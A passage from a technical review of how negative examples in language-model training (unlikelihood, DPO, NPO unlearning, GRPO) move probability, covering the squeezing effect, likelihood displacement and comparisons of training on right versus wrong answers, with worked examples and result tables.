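In the example, the right-hand side is 0.275 - 0.21, or 0.065. The probability of 408 is below that, so it falls. If k has more than half of the probability, the right-hand side is negative and every other token gains. If k is very unlikely, the right-hand side is close to the sum of the squares, and only the most likely tokens exceed it and gain.

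The effect also compounds, because a token that gains probability gets a larger push at the next step. If training continued with only the penalty, 398 would end up with nearly all the probability. Unlikelihood and a negative weight follow the same path here, but unlikelihood is far slower once 418 is rare. A fixed file of replacements leaves the right answer more than four times as likely as the penalty alone does. Any other training that keeps the remaining answers in proportion, such as cross-entropy on a good dataset alongside the penalty, does the same.

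*Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (2026), a paper on unlearning, assumes that the update leaves the ratios between the other tokens' probabilities unchanged, so that they share the removed probability in proportion to what they had. The last column of the table shows this outcome. Gradient descent on the penalty doesn't preserve these ratios. In one step, the ratio of token 398's probability to token 428's rises from 3.3 to 3.9. The paper's practical concern is that a synonym of the forgotten word takes over, which becomes a more serious problem if the most likely alternative gets more than its proportional share.

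### The squeezing effect in fine-tuned models

Ren and Sutherland (2024) named the squeezing effect in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*. They analysed one step with a negative weight on a softmax classifier and proved that the penalised label becomes less likely and the most likely of the other labels becomes more likely. The changes to the remaining labels are only a tendency, but Ren and Sutherland found that the squeeze is stronger when the model is already confident, and stronger still when the penalised label was unlikely to begin with.

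The four-token example shows why unlikely negatives matter. The table gives the result of one step with a weight of -1 for two choices of the bad token.

| Token | Start | Penalising B | Penalising D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.687 | 0.579 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.124 | 0.285 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.145 | 0.122 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.014 |

When the bad token is D, A gains 0.079. Less than half of that comes from D, and the rest comes from B and C, which nobody penalised. An unlikelihood step on D would hardly change the probabilities, raising A only to 0.505. So the condition on unlikely negatives matters mainly for bare negative weights and the rejected half of DPO.

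Ren and Sutherland looked for the same pattern in language models. They ran DPO on Pythia models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters and on two small Qwen1.5 models, using 5,000 preference pairs at a time. For 500 of the prompts, they tracked the log-probability of the preferred response, the rejected response, paraphrases of both, and unrelated sentences. After a while all of these were falling, so the probability must have been going to responses they weren't tracking.

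To find out, Ren and Sutherland recorded the probability of the model's most likely next token at every position in each preferred response. The sum of the logarithms rose from -113 to -63 over eight epochs. Ordinary fine-tuning had raised the log-probability of the preferred responses themselves only from -130 to -90. The missing probability had therefore gone to the tokens that the model already rated most likely. These tokens come from separate positions and need not form a coherent sentence. Ren and Sutherland suspect that this sharpening is one reason why models start to repeat phrases after long DPO training.

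To reduce the squeezing, they fine-tuned Qwen1.5-1.8B on both the preferred and the rejected responses, as positive examples, before running DPO. The rejected responses were then no longer unlikely, so penalising them caused less squeezing. Two other language models judged the result against a model trained the usual way, with only preferred responses in the first stage. The table shows how often each judge preferred the model first fine-tuned on both kinds of response.

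| DPO epochs | GPT-3.5 as judge | Claude 3 Haiku as judge |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47.3% | 46.8% |
| 2 | 65.2% | 51.5% |
| 4 | 69.3% | 60.5% |
| 6 | 66.7% | 54.3% |

Imitating the bad answers made the model slightly worse before DPO, but after DPO it did better than it would have without that step. The judges disagree about how large the benefit was, and the experiment used one small model and one dataset, so the result is stronger evidence for the mechanism than for the training recipe.

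Ren and Sutherland acknowledge a gap in the explanation, which is that DPO applies a positive and a negative update together. If both responses are single tokens in the same context, the positive update moves the logits by the preferred token's one-hot vector minus p, and the negative update moves them by p minus the rejected token's one-hot vector. The p terms cancel, which removes the squeeze. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025), a later and longer treatment, argues that the cancellation is weaker later in a response, because the two responses provide different contexts after the first token where they differ. It reports a controlled experiment on a two-word language model in which the paired updates did not fully cancel.

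*SPS* (2026) describes the same sharpening under GRPO. Penalising tokens that already have negligible probability barely lowers their probability but moves probability toward the dominant tokens, and the model's answers become less varied. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) treats negative updates as a normal part of preference learning and attributes the harm to those made when a rejected response is already extremely unlikely. It weakens the gradient at that stage, much like the fading weights described in the previous section.

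### Several unwanted tokens at once

Token-level unlikelihood usually penalises many tokens in the same place, since every earlier word counts as a repeat. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration*, pointed out that these penalties interfere. Each one raises the logits of all the other tokens, including the other unwanted ones. If C is the set of unwanted tokens, a descent step changes the logit of one of them, k, by

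-p_k [1 - Σ p_j / (1 - p_j)], with the sum over every j in C except k.

When the sum exceeds 1, the bracket is negative and the penalised token's logit goes up.

Suppose A, B and C in the four-token example are all unwanted and only D is acceptable. The table compares one step on three separate unlikelihood terms with one step on a single joint term, which is the negative log of the probability that the output is none of the three.

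| Token | Start | Three separate terms | One joint term |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.436 | 0.387 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.336 | 0.284 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.170 | 0.165 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.058 | 0.165 |

With separate terms, B and C both become more likely, and the total probability of the three bad tokens falls only from 0.95 to 0.942. This happens because the term against A is equivalent to training on a positive example drawn from the other tokens, and 60% of those draws are B. The joint term excludes all three bad tokens from the draw, leaving only D. It lowers the logits of all three, although C still gains some probability because A loses so much.

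The interference occurs only under fairly extreme conditions. The sum can exceed 1 only if the other unwanted tokens together have more than half of the probability. Cross-entropy on the true next token also pushes down the logits of all the unwanted tokens, so if the two losses have equal weight, the sum must exceed 2 before an unwanted logit rises. A model stuck in a loop may well meet these conditions, since it gives most of its probability to words it has already used.

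Jiang and colleagues also object that unlikelihood promotes irrelevant tokens (those that are neither correct nor repeats). It raises their logits but not always their probabilities, since the fourth answer's probability falls in the opening example.

Their alternative, the contrastive token loss, specifies where the probability should go. It compares each unwanted token with the true next token, raises the logit of the true one, lowers those of the unwanted ones and leaves all other logits unchanged. They fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text with each loss and measured greedy continuations.

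| Training | Repeated four-word sequences | Perplexity, long passages | Perplexity, 50-token passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 50.9% | 18.01 | 25.95 |
| Token-level unlikelihood | 33.9% | 18.93 | 26.63 |
| Token-level, then sequence-level | 14.4% | 18.88 | 27.41 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 18.72 | 64.01 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – | – |

The contrastive loss nearly eliminated repetition but made the model much worse at predicting short passages. The comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from specifying where the probability goes, because the method also penalised only the previous 60 tokens instead of the whole context. The model tested was also small and from the GPT-2 generation.

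### When the preferred response loses probability too

In DPO, the probability taken from the rejected response doesn't always go to the preferred one, even though a person has named it as better. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) studied cases in which the preferred response also becomes less likely, which they call likelihood displacement. The loss still improves because the preferred response becomes more likely relative to the rejected one. They regard the displacement as benign if the probability goes to responses that are just as good, and as catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

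They reduced the problem to single prompts with one-token answers. Each prompt contained a statement, and the model had to say whether it agreed. They fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers and then ran DPO on one prompt at a time. The probabilities below are averages over ten runs, at the start and at the lowest point during training.

| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Notable gains elsewhere |
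|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 to 0.27 | other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" with a space, "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.77 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | other spellings of "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | other spellings of "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

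Many of the losses in probability are harmless because the probability moves to a different token that gives the same answer, such as "Yes" with a space in front. The harmful cases occur when the preferred and rejected answers mean nearly the same thing. For example, a model trained to prefer "No" to "Never" became more likely to answer "Yes".

This can happen because a language model computes all its logits from one internal vector, the hidden state, by comparing it with a vector for each token. To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the hidden state in the direction of the difference between their vectors. If training could change each token's logit independently, the paired update would raise the logit of "No", lower that of "Never" and leave that of "Yes" unchanged, so the probability of "No" would always rise.

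For example, suppose a preference loss favors "No" over "Never", and one coordinate of the hidden state measures agreement. Raising that coordinate by 1 changes the logit of "Yes" by +1, "No" by -1 and "Never" by -2. This increases the gap between "No" and "Never" by 1, so the loss pushes the hidden state toward agreement. If "Yes", "No" and "Never" start with probabilities of 0.10, 0.80 and 0.10, one step of size 1 changes them to 0.47, 0.51 and 0.02. The loss improves because "No" goes from 8 times as likely as "Never" to about 22 times as likely, but both become less likely and "Yes" gains the probability they lose. In a real model, the token vectors also change in a way that helps the preferred token, so the outcome depends on which effect is stronger.

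For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a score from the hidden states, called CHES (centered hidden embedding similarity). They summed the hidden states over all positions of each response, took the inner product of the preferred and rejected sums, and subtracted the squared length of the preferred sum. A high score means that the model represents the two responses similarly. They sorted pairs from a preference dataset by this score and trained separate models on groups of 512 pairs. The higher a group's scores, the more the probability of its preferred responses fell, and in groups with low scores it rose. Neither the number of edits separating the two texts nor a comparison of only their last hidden states predicted this displacement.

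Their most serious result concerns safety training. They had two chat models write two answers to each of a set of unsafe requests, marked refusals as preferred, and ran DPO solely to make the models refuse. Instead, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT and from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with similar falls on held-out prompts. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers had been refusals, so most of the training pushed down one refusal in favour of another, much as with "No" and "Never".

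The models had written these answers themselves, so the rejected ones were presumably not very unlikely, and the squeeze on unlikely negatives is probably not the main cause. Sampling from the current model may therefore reduce the squeeze without removing the other hazard.

Three changes to the training prevented the drop. One was adding a cross-entropy term on the preferred answers. Another was keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected scores, which raised the refusal rate more than the cross-entropy term did. This filter didn't change the loss, so the drop can come from the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rate dropped again, so the filter has to discard at least 85% of the data. The third change was using more varied answers, written by a range of other models and graded by people.

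These are results about models from 2024, and small ones. Later papers have kept the problem and argued about its cause:

- *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) measured a single DPO step. The preferred response gained, the rejected one lost, and unrelated responses hardly changed, but lightly edited versions of the preferred response gained too. The paper suggests that this spillover may cause displacement. If so, much of it would be benign.
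- *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) describes a tendency of DPO to drive both probabilities to zero, and looks for variants of the loss that resist it.
- *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* (2026) blames the lack of normalisation in the reward that DPO implies, and adds a term that conserves the total probability of each pair.
- *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026), from September, still calls displacement a critical issue. It argues that pairs of similar responses may contain useful information even when a loss based on their difference handles them badly, which counts against filtering them out.

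Of these, conserving the pair's total probability is the most relevant here. If the total can't change, any probability the rejected response loses must go to the preferred one, so the term determines where that probability goes, which the negative half of DPO does not.

### Whether the destination stays the same during training

Most of the calculations so far cover a single training step. Over thousands of steps the model changes, and so do the outputs that gain the probability a negative update removes. Wang and colleagues tested whether these updates have a consistent cumulative effect in their study of negative learning.

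In their method, endpoint probing, the endpoints are the finished model's responses to held-out prompts. At each saved checkpoint, they compute two gradients, one for the cross-entropy loss on the endpoints and one for the training loss. The inner product of the two gradients gives a score, which is positive if the next update would make the endpoints more likely and negative if it would make them less likely. Because gradients add, they can compute the score separately for the positive and negative parts of a loss. The score agreed almost perfectly with the actual effect of a single update.

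| Training | Prompts for endpoints | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | held out | none | toward the endpoints throughout |
| DPO | same kind as in training | toward | no clear effect |
| DPO | a related but different set | toward, later away | away, later toward |
| PPO and GRPO | held out | toward | away |

NPO, the unlearning method that has only a negative term, behaved as though it had a fixed target. The scores were positive at every checkpoint for two Llama 3.2 models that were learning to forget facts about invented authors. They had to be positive on average, because the negative term was the only training signal and each model's final responses are presumably more likely at the end of training than at the start. Positive scores at every checkpoint are more informative, because they indicate that the target stayed the same throughout training.

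For DPO, the negative part seems to matter mainly for unfamiliar prompts and late in training. Wang and colleagues trained models on one collection of prompts and took the eventual answers from another collection with similar requests. The rejected responses pushed the models away from those answers early in training and toward them later, while the preferred responses did the reverse. Each part was still useful while it pushed away, since removing the negative part early or the positive part late lowered the trained model's win rate. Gradually shifting the weight from preferred to rejected responses produced higher win rates than the standard method.

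In PPO and GRPO, the negative part opposed the endpoints throughout and roughly cancelled the positive part. Wang and colleagues consider this consistent with exploration, in which penalties keep the model from settling too early on what already earns a reward, but they add that the scores don't show whether this led the model to find anything better. The near-zero total is a little puzzling, since training did reach those endpoints. The optimiser's rescaling of gradients, other terms in the loss or steps between the checkpoints might explain it.

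These findings limit what one can conclude from the squeezing effect. A single negative update does shift probability toward the model's most likely alternatives, but in reinforcement learning these shifts didn't add up to a steady movement toward the final answers. A plausible reason is that the model keeps sampling. If 398 becomes the most likely wrong answer, the model produces it more often, the checker rejects it more often, and training then lowers its probability. Training on a fixed file that penalises only 418 never corrects the rise in 398.

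### When the model's next choice is good

The probability can settle on outputs that are also bad. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) tracked the probabilities of paraphrases while NPO removed a text, and found that much of the probability stayed with likely rewordings of the forbidden content. The model no longer produced the exact sentence, but its output was considerably closer in meaning to that sentence than the output of a model retrained without it. A test that checks only for the original wording would count this as success.

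*ReLearn* (2025) notes that suppressing the top token can promote the runner-up, which may be just as sensitive, and that if training then suppresses the runner-up too, probability spreads over random tokens. In models that start with one dominant token, the spread begins at once. This fits the earlier rule that every other token gains when the penalised one has more than half of the probability. The extreme case is the collapse into gibberish that *Negative Preference Optimization* reports for plain gradient ascent.

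In mathematics, not specifying where the probability goes has often helped, as it did for the models that Zhu and colleagues trained only on wrong answers. Nobody had to write a better answer, and the model could keep several good ways of solving a problem where a positive example would have favoured one. This may not help when the bad output is a home address, because the most likely alternative may be the same address in another format. The refusal experiment falls between these cases, because many of the alternatives to a given refusal were other refusals, but the probability still went to compliance.

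To predict which case is likely to apply, one can sample many answers to each prompt from the model before training, remove the answer to be penalised, and have a checker grade the rest. This gives the share of remaining answers that are good and the grade of the most common one. For 17 × 24, the share is 7% and the most common remaining answer is wrong. If training will apply the penalty alone for a long time, the grade of the most common remaining answer matters more, because the squeeze moves most of the probability to that answer. If that answer is right, there is little need for a written replacement.

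This forecast ignores shared parameters, which decided the outcome in the cases of "No" and "Never", so it needs to be checked after a short run of training. The check should use absolute probabilities, since the gap between a preferred and a rejected response can widen while both become less likely. Endpoint probing could be used for this with different endpoints. Wang and colleagues used whatever the finished model wrote. With answers already known to be good or bad, the score of the negative part would show directly which of the two it makes more likely, on both familiar and unfamiliar prompts. Training a second copy of the model on written replacements for the same bad outputs would then show whether specifying where the probability should go would have worked better.

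All of this requires a checker that can grade answers nobody anticipated. Arithmetic answers are easy to check, and a judge model can grade refusals. Razin and colleagues note that for responses in general, it is hard to describe which kinds gain probability, let alone tell whether they are better or worse than what the model would have said before.

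## What is lost when negative examples are left out

A developer who trains only on good outputs discards every judgment that an output was bad. Good examples might make up for this, but possibly only with more samples or computation. How much more is needed depends first on how much information a rejection carries.

### The information in a rejection

Let p be the model's probability for an output. Relative to the model, learning that this output is the right one gives -log₂(p) bits of information, and learning that it is wrong gives -log₂(1 - p) bits. (One bit is the information from a fair coin toss.) The second quantity is the unlikelihood loss with a base-2 logarithm. It also equals the KL divergence from the model's distribution with that output removed to the original distribution, so it measures how far the rejection should move the model.

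| Model's probability for the output | Bits if it is right | Bits if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 0.3 | 1.7 | 0.51 |
| 0.05 | 4.3 | 0.074 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | 0.0014 |

When a model assigns an output a probability of 0.001, learning that the output is right provides about 7,000 times as much information as learning that it is wrong. The negative examples worth having are therefore mistakes the model is likely to make.

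In the example of 17 × 24, rejecting 398 gives 1 bit. The probability of 418 is then 0.6, so rejecting it gives 1.3 bits, and rejecting 428, now at 0.75, gives 2 bits. The total is 4.3 bits, the same as the correct answer, 408, would have given by itself. Three rejections are enough because the model assigns probability to only four answers. For a question with thousands of plausible answers, one correct answer can replace thousands of rejections.

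This is also a reason to take negatives from the current model, which produces its likely mistakes most often. A wrong answer from another model may have a tiny probability under the current model, in which case rejecting it teaches almost nothing. But as calculated earlier, a bare negative weight pushes hardest on such outputs.

The calculation treats outputs as unrelated, which makes it a poor guide to long answers. The 200-token response discussed earlier has a probability of about 4 × 10⁻²⁰, so ruling out that exact text gives about 6 × 10⁻²⁰ bits of information. Rejecting a long answer is useful only if the model also becomes less likely to make the same mistake in different words. How well this works depends on the network, so the value of negatives has to be measured.

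### Near misses

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, compared wrong answers of different plausibility. They used ordinary cross-entropy to train two adapters (small add-ons) for the 2023 model Mistral-7B, one on questions with right answers and the other on questions with wrong answers. To answer a multiple-choice question, the program subtracts the second adapter's log-likelihood for each option from the first's and picks the option with the highest result. The negative examples are therefore ordinary training data, and the subtraction happens only when the model is used.

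On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the original model scored 60%. Training on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%, and adding the adapter for wrong answers raised it to 81%. Doubling the number of wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 points, whereas each doubling of the right answers added less than one.

The combined system had twice as many examples as the one trained on right answers, but this doesn't explain the gain. Hamdan and Yuret got similar results when they replaced the first adapter with the untrained model and so trained only on wrong answers.

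They then varied the wrong answers. Wrong options from the same question worked best, followed by answers to other science questions, then text from an unrelated test, such as "is playing the piano" for a question about chemical compounds. This order agrees with the calculation, since plausible answers are the ones a model is likely to give. But even the unrelated text raised accuracy to 70%, and rejecting it should provide almost no information. Subtracting a second likelihood may help in some other way, perhaps by cancelling the model's general preference for common phrases.

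Hamdan and Yuret argue that a few hundred wrong answers can't contain much knowledge about the test questions, so the model must have had that knowledge already. The second adapter may instead have learned what the wrong options in a test look like. This is a particular concern for HellaSwag, their other benchmark, where a language model wrote the wrong options and accuracy rose from 85% to 96%. Training the second adapter on the wrong options without their questions would help separate the two explanations. The method also only chooses between given options, so the experiment measures accuracy but not the variety of what a model writes.

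### Training on right or wrong answers alone

Zhu and colleagues tested generation directly in the runs described earlier, which trained on only right or only wrong answers. They used eight sampled answers to each of 1,024 problems at a time. The table adds a second test and more training methods to those results. It shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved at least once in a given number of attempts. AIME 2025 is a competition with 30 problems. The last row is Zhu and colleagues' own variant, which uses all the answers but multiplies the weight of right ones by 0.1.

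| Training | MATH, 1 attempt | MATH, 8 | MATH, 256 | AIME 2025, 1 attempt | AIME 2025, 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 88.4 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 84.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 90.1 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 88.4 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 90.2 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Leaving out the wrong answers lowered first-attempt accuracy only slightly on MATH and not at all on AIME. But it reduced the diversity of the model's answers, and with four or more attempts at each MATH problem, the model trained only on right answers did worse than the untrained model. Training on wrong answers preserved the model's range on MATH but did not extend it, since the 256-attempt score did not rise above its starting value. On AIME it appeared to extend the range, but by only two problems.

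Both runs used answers from the model being trained, so their data was about equally fresh. They differed in the number of examples, because each run discarded part of every batch. The run on right answers lost diversity even though it probably had more examples, since the model was right more often than wrong, at least at the lower temperature used for testing.

The effect was stronger in Qwen3-4B, which can either reason at length or answer directly. In its direct mode, training on wrong answers raised first-attempt accuracy on MATH to 94.0%, close to the 94.5% it reaches with long reasoning. Training on right answers did not raise accuracy. The model already had the skill, and right answers written in the direct mode apparently reinforced its weaker, direct style of answering.

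Mu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting Long Reasoning Models*, ran a similar comparison on two models already trained to reason at length. They calculated GRPO's weights from all the answers, then removed either the right or the wrong ones before the update. They trained each model until it stopped improving, so the results compare final performance rather than training speed. The table gives average first-attempt accuracy, with four tests outside the training domain combined into one score.

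| Training | AIME 2024, 1.5B | Other tests, 1.5B | AIME 2024, 7B | Other tests, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 41.3 | 55.3 | 59.8 |
| Right answers only | 34.0 | 44.1 | 49.2 | 61.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 35.0 | 46.1 | 54.9 | 64.7 |
| Both | 36.4 | 44.9 | 54.4 | 64.7 |

In experiments by Mu and colleagues, leaving out the wrong answers also lowered accuracy, especially in the larger model. They conclude that right answers help a model fit its training data, while wrong answers help it generalise. When they added distracting examples to the prompts, the 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 45.4% after training on wrong answers and 39.7% after training on right ones.

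The length limit may explain part of this. During training, the models could write at most 8,192 tokens, so every answer marked right was fairly short. The tests allowed 32,768 tokens. After training on right answers alone, the larger model scored 47.9% on AIME with the shorter limit and 49.2% with the longer one. Before training, the longer limit had raised its score by 16 points. A model that imitates only short successes may lose the ability to use a longer answer. If so, the model would be missing the information that long answers are acceptable, which longer positive examples could also supply.

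### When the model rarely succeeds

The models in these experiments already solved many of the problems. In *Mirage or Method?*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison on tasks the models could hardly do. Every run used 300 steps of DAPO, a refinement of GRPO. The table shows percentage accuracy. SynLogic is a collection of artificial logic puzzles.

| Model and test | Before training | Wrong only | Right only | Both |
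|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 40.8 | 68.7 | 70.3 | 71.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | 32.5 | 36.9 | 35.7 | 38.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5 | 1.5 | 24.8 | 42.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic | 0.8 | 0.0 | 13.0 | 21.0 |

On mathematics, training on wrong answers alone worked nearly as well as training on right answers or on both, but on the puzzles the models learned nothing from wrong answers. There were far more wrong answers than right ones to train on, so a shortage of examples didn't cause the failure.

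The information calculation predicts this. If a model succeeds 1.5% of the time and its confidence is about right, a verdict of "wrong" carries 0.02 bits and a verdict of "right" carries 6. This estimate is crude because success rates differ between puzzles, but the ratio is nearly 300, so some error would not change the conclusion. The earlier identity supports the same conclusion, since the average push from wrong answers shrinks along with the odds of being right. A model trained with DAPO also learns nothing from a group of answers that are all wrong, and such groups are common on the hardest puzzles.

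Wu and colleagues conclude that negative-only training works mainly when a model already has the relevant skill, which they measure by how often it succeeds within several attempts. But in mathematics, where they class Llama as a weak match for the task, training on wrong answers alone did slightly better than training on right answers alone.

The puzzles also provide some of the best evidence that leaving out negatives hurts performance. Wrong answers were useless by themselves, but adding them to the right ones raised Qwen's accuracy from 24.8% to 42.6%. This is probably because discarding wrong answers adds variance, especially when a model is usually wrong. The wrong answers may therefore have helped more by reducing variance than by adding knowledge. If so, larger batches would recover some of the lost accuracy without a negative term, though Wu and colleagues did not test this.

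Training on wrong answers kept Qwen's output more varied in both mathematics and the puzzles, but on the puzzles the extra variety was mostly other wrong answers and did not help.

### Learning from rejections alone

Zhu and colleagues could train on wrong answers alone because they kept sampling new answers from the model, so a mistake was no longer penalized once the model stopped making it. Training on a fixed file of rejected answers keeps penalizing them even after that point, so something else has to limit how far the model changes.

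*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) reports stable learning from negative feedback alone, for language models and sequential decision tasks. The method extends a version of expectation-maximization that maximises the probability of a good outcome. Earlier methods of this kind imitated good examples and ignored bad ones, but this one can learn from either or both.

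The mixture formula from *NFT* shows what an anchor must do in this setting. If c is the share of the reference model's answers that are right, rearranging the formula gives

c · (right answers) = (all reference answers) - (1 - c) · (wrong answers)

The first term on the right-hand side trains the model to imitate everything the reference model writes, which anchors it to the reference model. Up to a constant, this term's loss is the KL divergence from the reference model to the trained one. The second term puts a negative weight on the wrong answers.

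Suppose the reference model answers 17 × 24 correctly 5% of the time, and multiply the anchor by b.

| Strength of the anchor, b | Final probability of 408 |
|---|---|
| less than 1 | no minimum |
| 1 | 1 |
| 1.1 | 0.37 |
| 2 | 0.095 |

When the anchor strength b is below 1, the wrong answers have negative net weights. A strong anchor makes training stable but also keeps most of the old mistakes. At b = 2, the result is the same as training on the reference model's own answers after deleting half of the wrong ones, so an ordinary training file can reproduce it.

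The anchor also brings unlabelled right answers into the data. If the reference model never wrote 408, the trained model would not learn it, however strong the anchor. Negative feedback alone can therefore only select among answers the model already gives, which is consistent with the failure on the logic puzzles.

### Removing negatives and fresh samples separately

Many comparisons between positive and negative training also change where the data come from. *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024) studied both factors. According to Mu and colleagues' summary, it found that pushing down bad responses concentrated probability on high-reward ones faster than supervised training on good responses did. This finding is about speed and doesn't show that good examples could never reach the same result.

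The best-known figure comes from Setlur and colleagues (2024), who trained models on mathematics. They found that adding the model's own wrong solutions, with credit or blame for each step, gave results similar to those from eight times as much synthetic data. The figure measures data, not computation, and judging individual steps takes additional sampling. They also found that replacing a stronger model's correct solutions with the model's own had already doubled the efficiency, so the gain from the negatives over that better baseline is closer to fourfold.

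*Aletheia* (Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych, 2026) separates the two ingredients for verifiers, models that judge computer programs without running them. The verifiers were trained to pick the one correct program from a list of two to five. Each method used 781 updates and the same effective batch size. The table gives average accuracy on four test sets, where random choice would score 32.1%.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
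|---|---|---|---|
| Right judgements only, stored in advance | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 |
| Right and wrong, stored in advance (DPO) | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 |
| Right judgements only, freshly sampled | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 |
| Right and wrong, freshly sampled (GRPO) | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 |

Leaving out the negative examples lowered scores by 12 to 13 points at every model size when the samples were fresh, and by about 15 points in the two larger models when the data was stored. Using fresh samples mattered less in the larger models. Replacing GRPO with DPO lowered scores by 23 points in the smallest model and 7 in the largest. The smallest DPO model often failed to give a readable verdict, which accounts for much of its low score.

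Venkatkrishna and colleagues also tested whether more computation at test time could close the gap. A majority vote over eight judgements from a model trained only on correct ones was still less accurate than a single judgement from the GRPO model.

The two methods had the same number of updates but differed in other ways. At 14 billion parameters, a step cost $12.91 without negatives and $36.99 with them, so the positive-only run could have had almost three times as many steps for the same money. More steps might not have helped, since its reward stopped rising and even fell at larger sizes. The methods also used different learning rates, and only GRPO had a KL penalty and gave more weight to rare successes.

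The choice of positive examples mattered just as much. The 14-billion-parameter model reached 51.2% accuracy when trained on every correct judgement it sampled, and 67.2% when trained on at most five per problem, which kept easy problems from dominating. This 16-point gain is larger than the remaining 13-point gap to GRPO, so some of that gap might come from imperfect selection of positive examples. With one run per setting, it's hard to say how much.

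Negatives also helped least on lists whose wrong programs passed at least 70% of their tests, where one might expect them to help most. On these lists, the 14-billion-parameter model scored 65.2% without negatives and 66.8% with them. However, the training lists contained only wrong programs that failed at least half of their tests. The models had not been trained on near misses, so this result doesn't conflict with Hamdan and Yuret's finding.

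Training on deliberately chosen bad text can help even when the loss stays the same. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher scores each token by how much more probable it is under the teacher than under the student. A token that is less probable under the teacher gets a negative weight. Hwang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Distillation with Negative-Policy Rollouts*, replaced some or all of the student's text with text from a weaker model, so that the teacher corrects more poor choices.

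With the batch size and number of steps unchanged, this raised the average mathematics score of Qwen3-1.7B from 48.3 to 56.3 when the weaker model wrote all the text. The gains were much smaller, about one to two points, for models that reasoned at length before answering. The weaker model's text can be written before training begins, which suggests that negatives don't have to be fresh. But the teacher's scores still have to be compared with the current student at every step, so a fixed file of text doesn't replace the loss.

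### The comparison nobody has run

All the positive-only runs described here discard the wrong answers completely. This removes both the negative term and the information in the rejected answers, so the runs can't show which removal hurt performance. The same limitation applies to the gap between NFT and rejection-sampling fine-tuning, and to TOPR's advantage over training on correct answers.

The experiment lacks an arm that turns the wrong answers into positive targets by removing each rejected token from the model's own next-token probabilities, as in the earlier construction. Recalculating these targets at every training step would only reproduce the negative loss, so the useful test is to calculate them once, freeze them and see how long they remain a good substitute for that loss.

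Such an experiment would start every run from the same checkpoint, with the same sampled answers and the same checker:

1. Train on right and wrong answers with positive and negative weights.
2. Train on the right answers alone, giving each the weight it had in the first run.
3. Train as in the second run, and add the frozen targets made from the wrong answers.
4. Train on right answers alone, but sample more of them until the total cost equals that of the first run.

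The second run keeps the extra weight on hard problems, which several of the comparisons above removed along with the negatives. If the third run matched the first while the second fell behind, the wrong answers would be useful but the negative loss would be unnecessary. If the fourth run also matched the first, negatives would mainly reduce the amount of sampling needed.

The researchers would need to repeat all four runs on tasks the model initially solves about 1%, 40% and 90% of the time, because the value of a rejection changes a lot over that range. They would also need to measure both first-attempt accuracy and the share of problems solved given many attempts, because on MATH the models trained on right and on wrong answers scored within two points of each other on first attempts.
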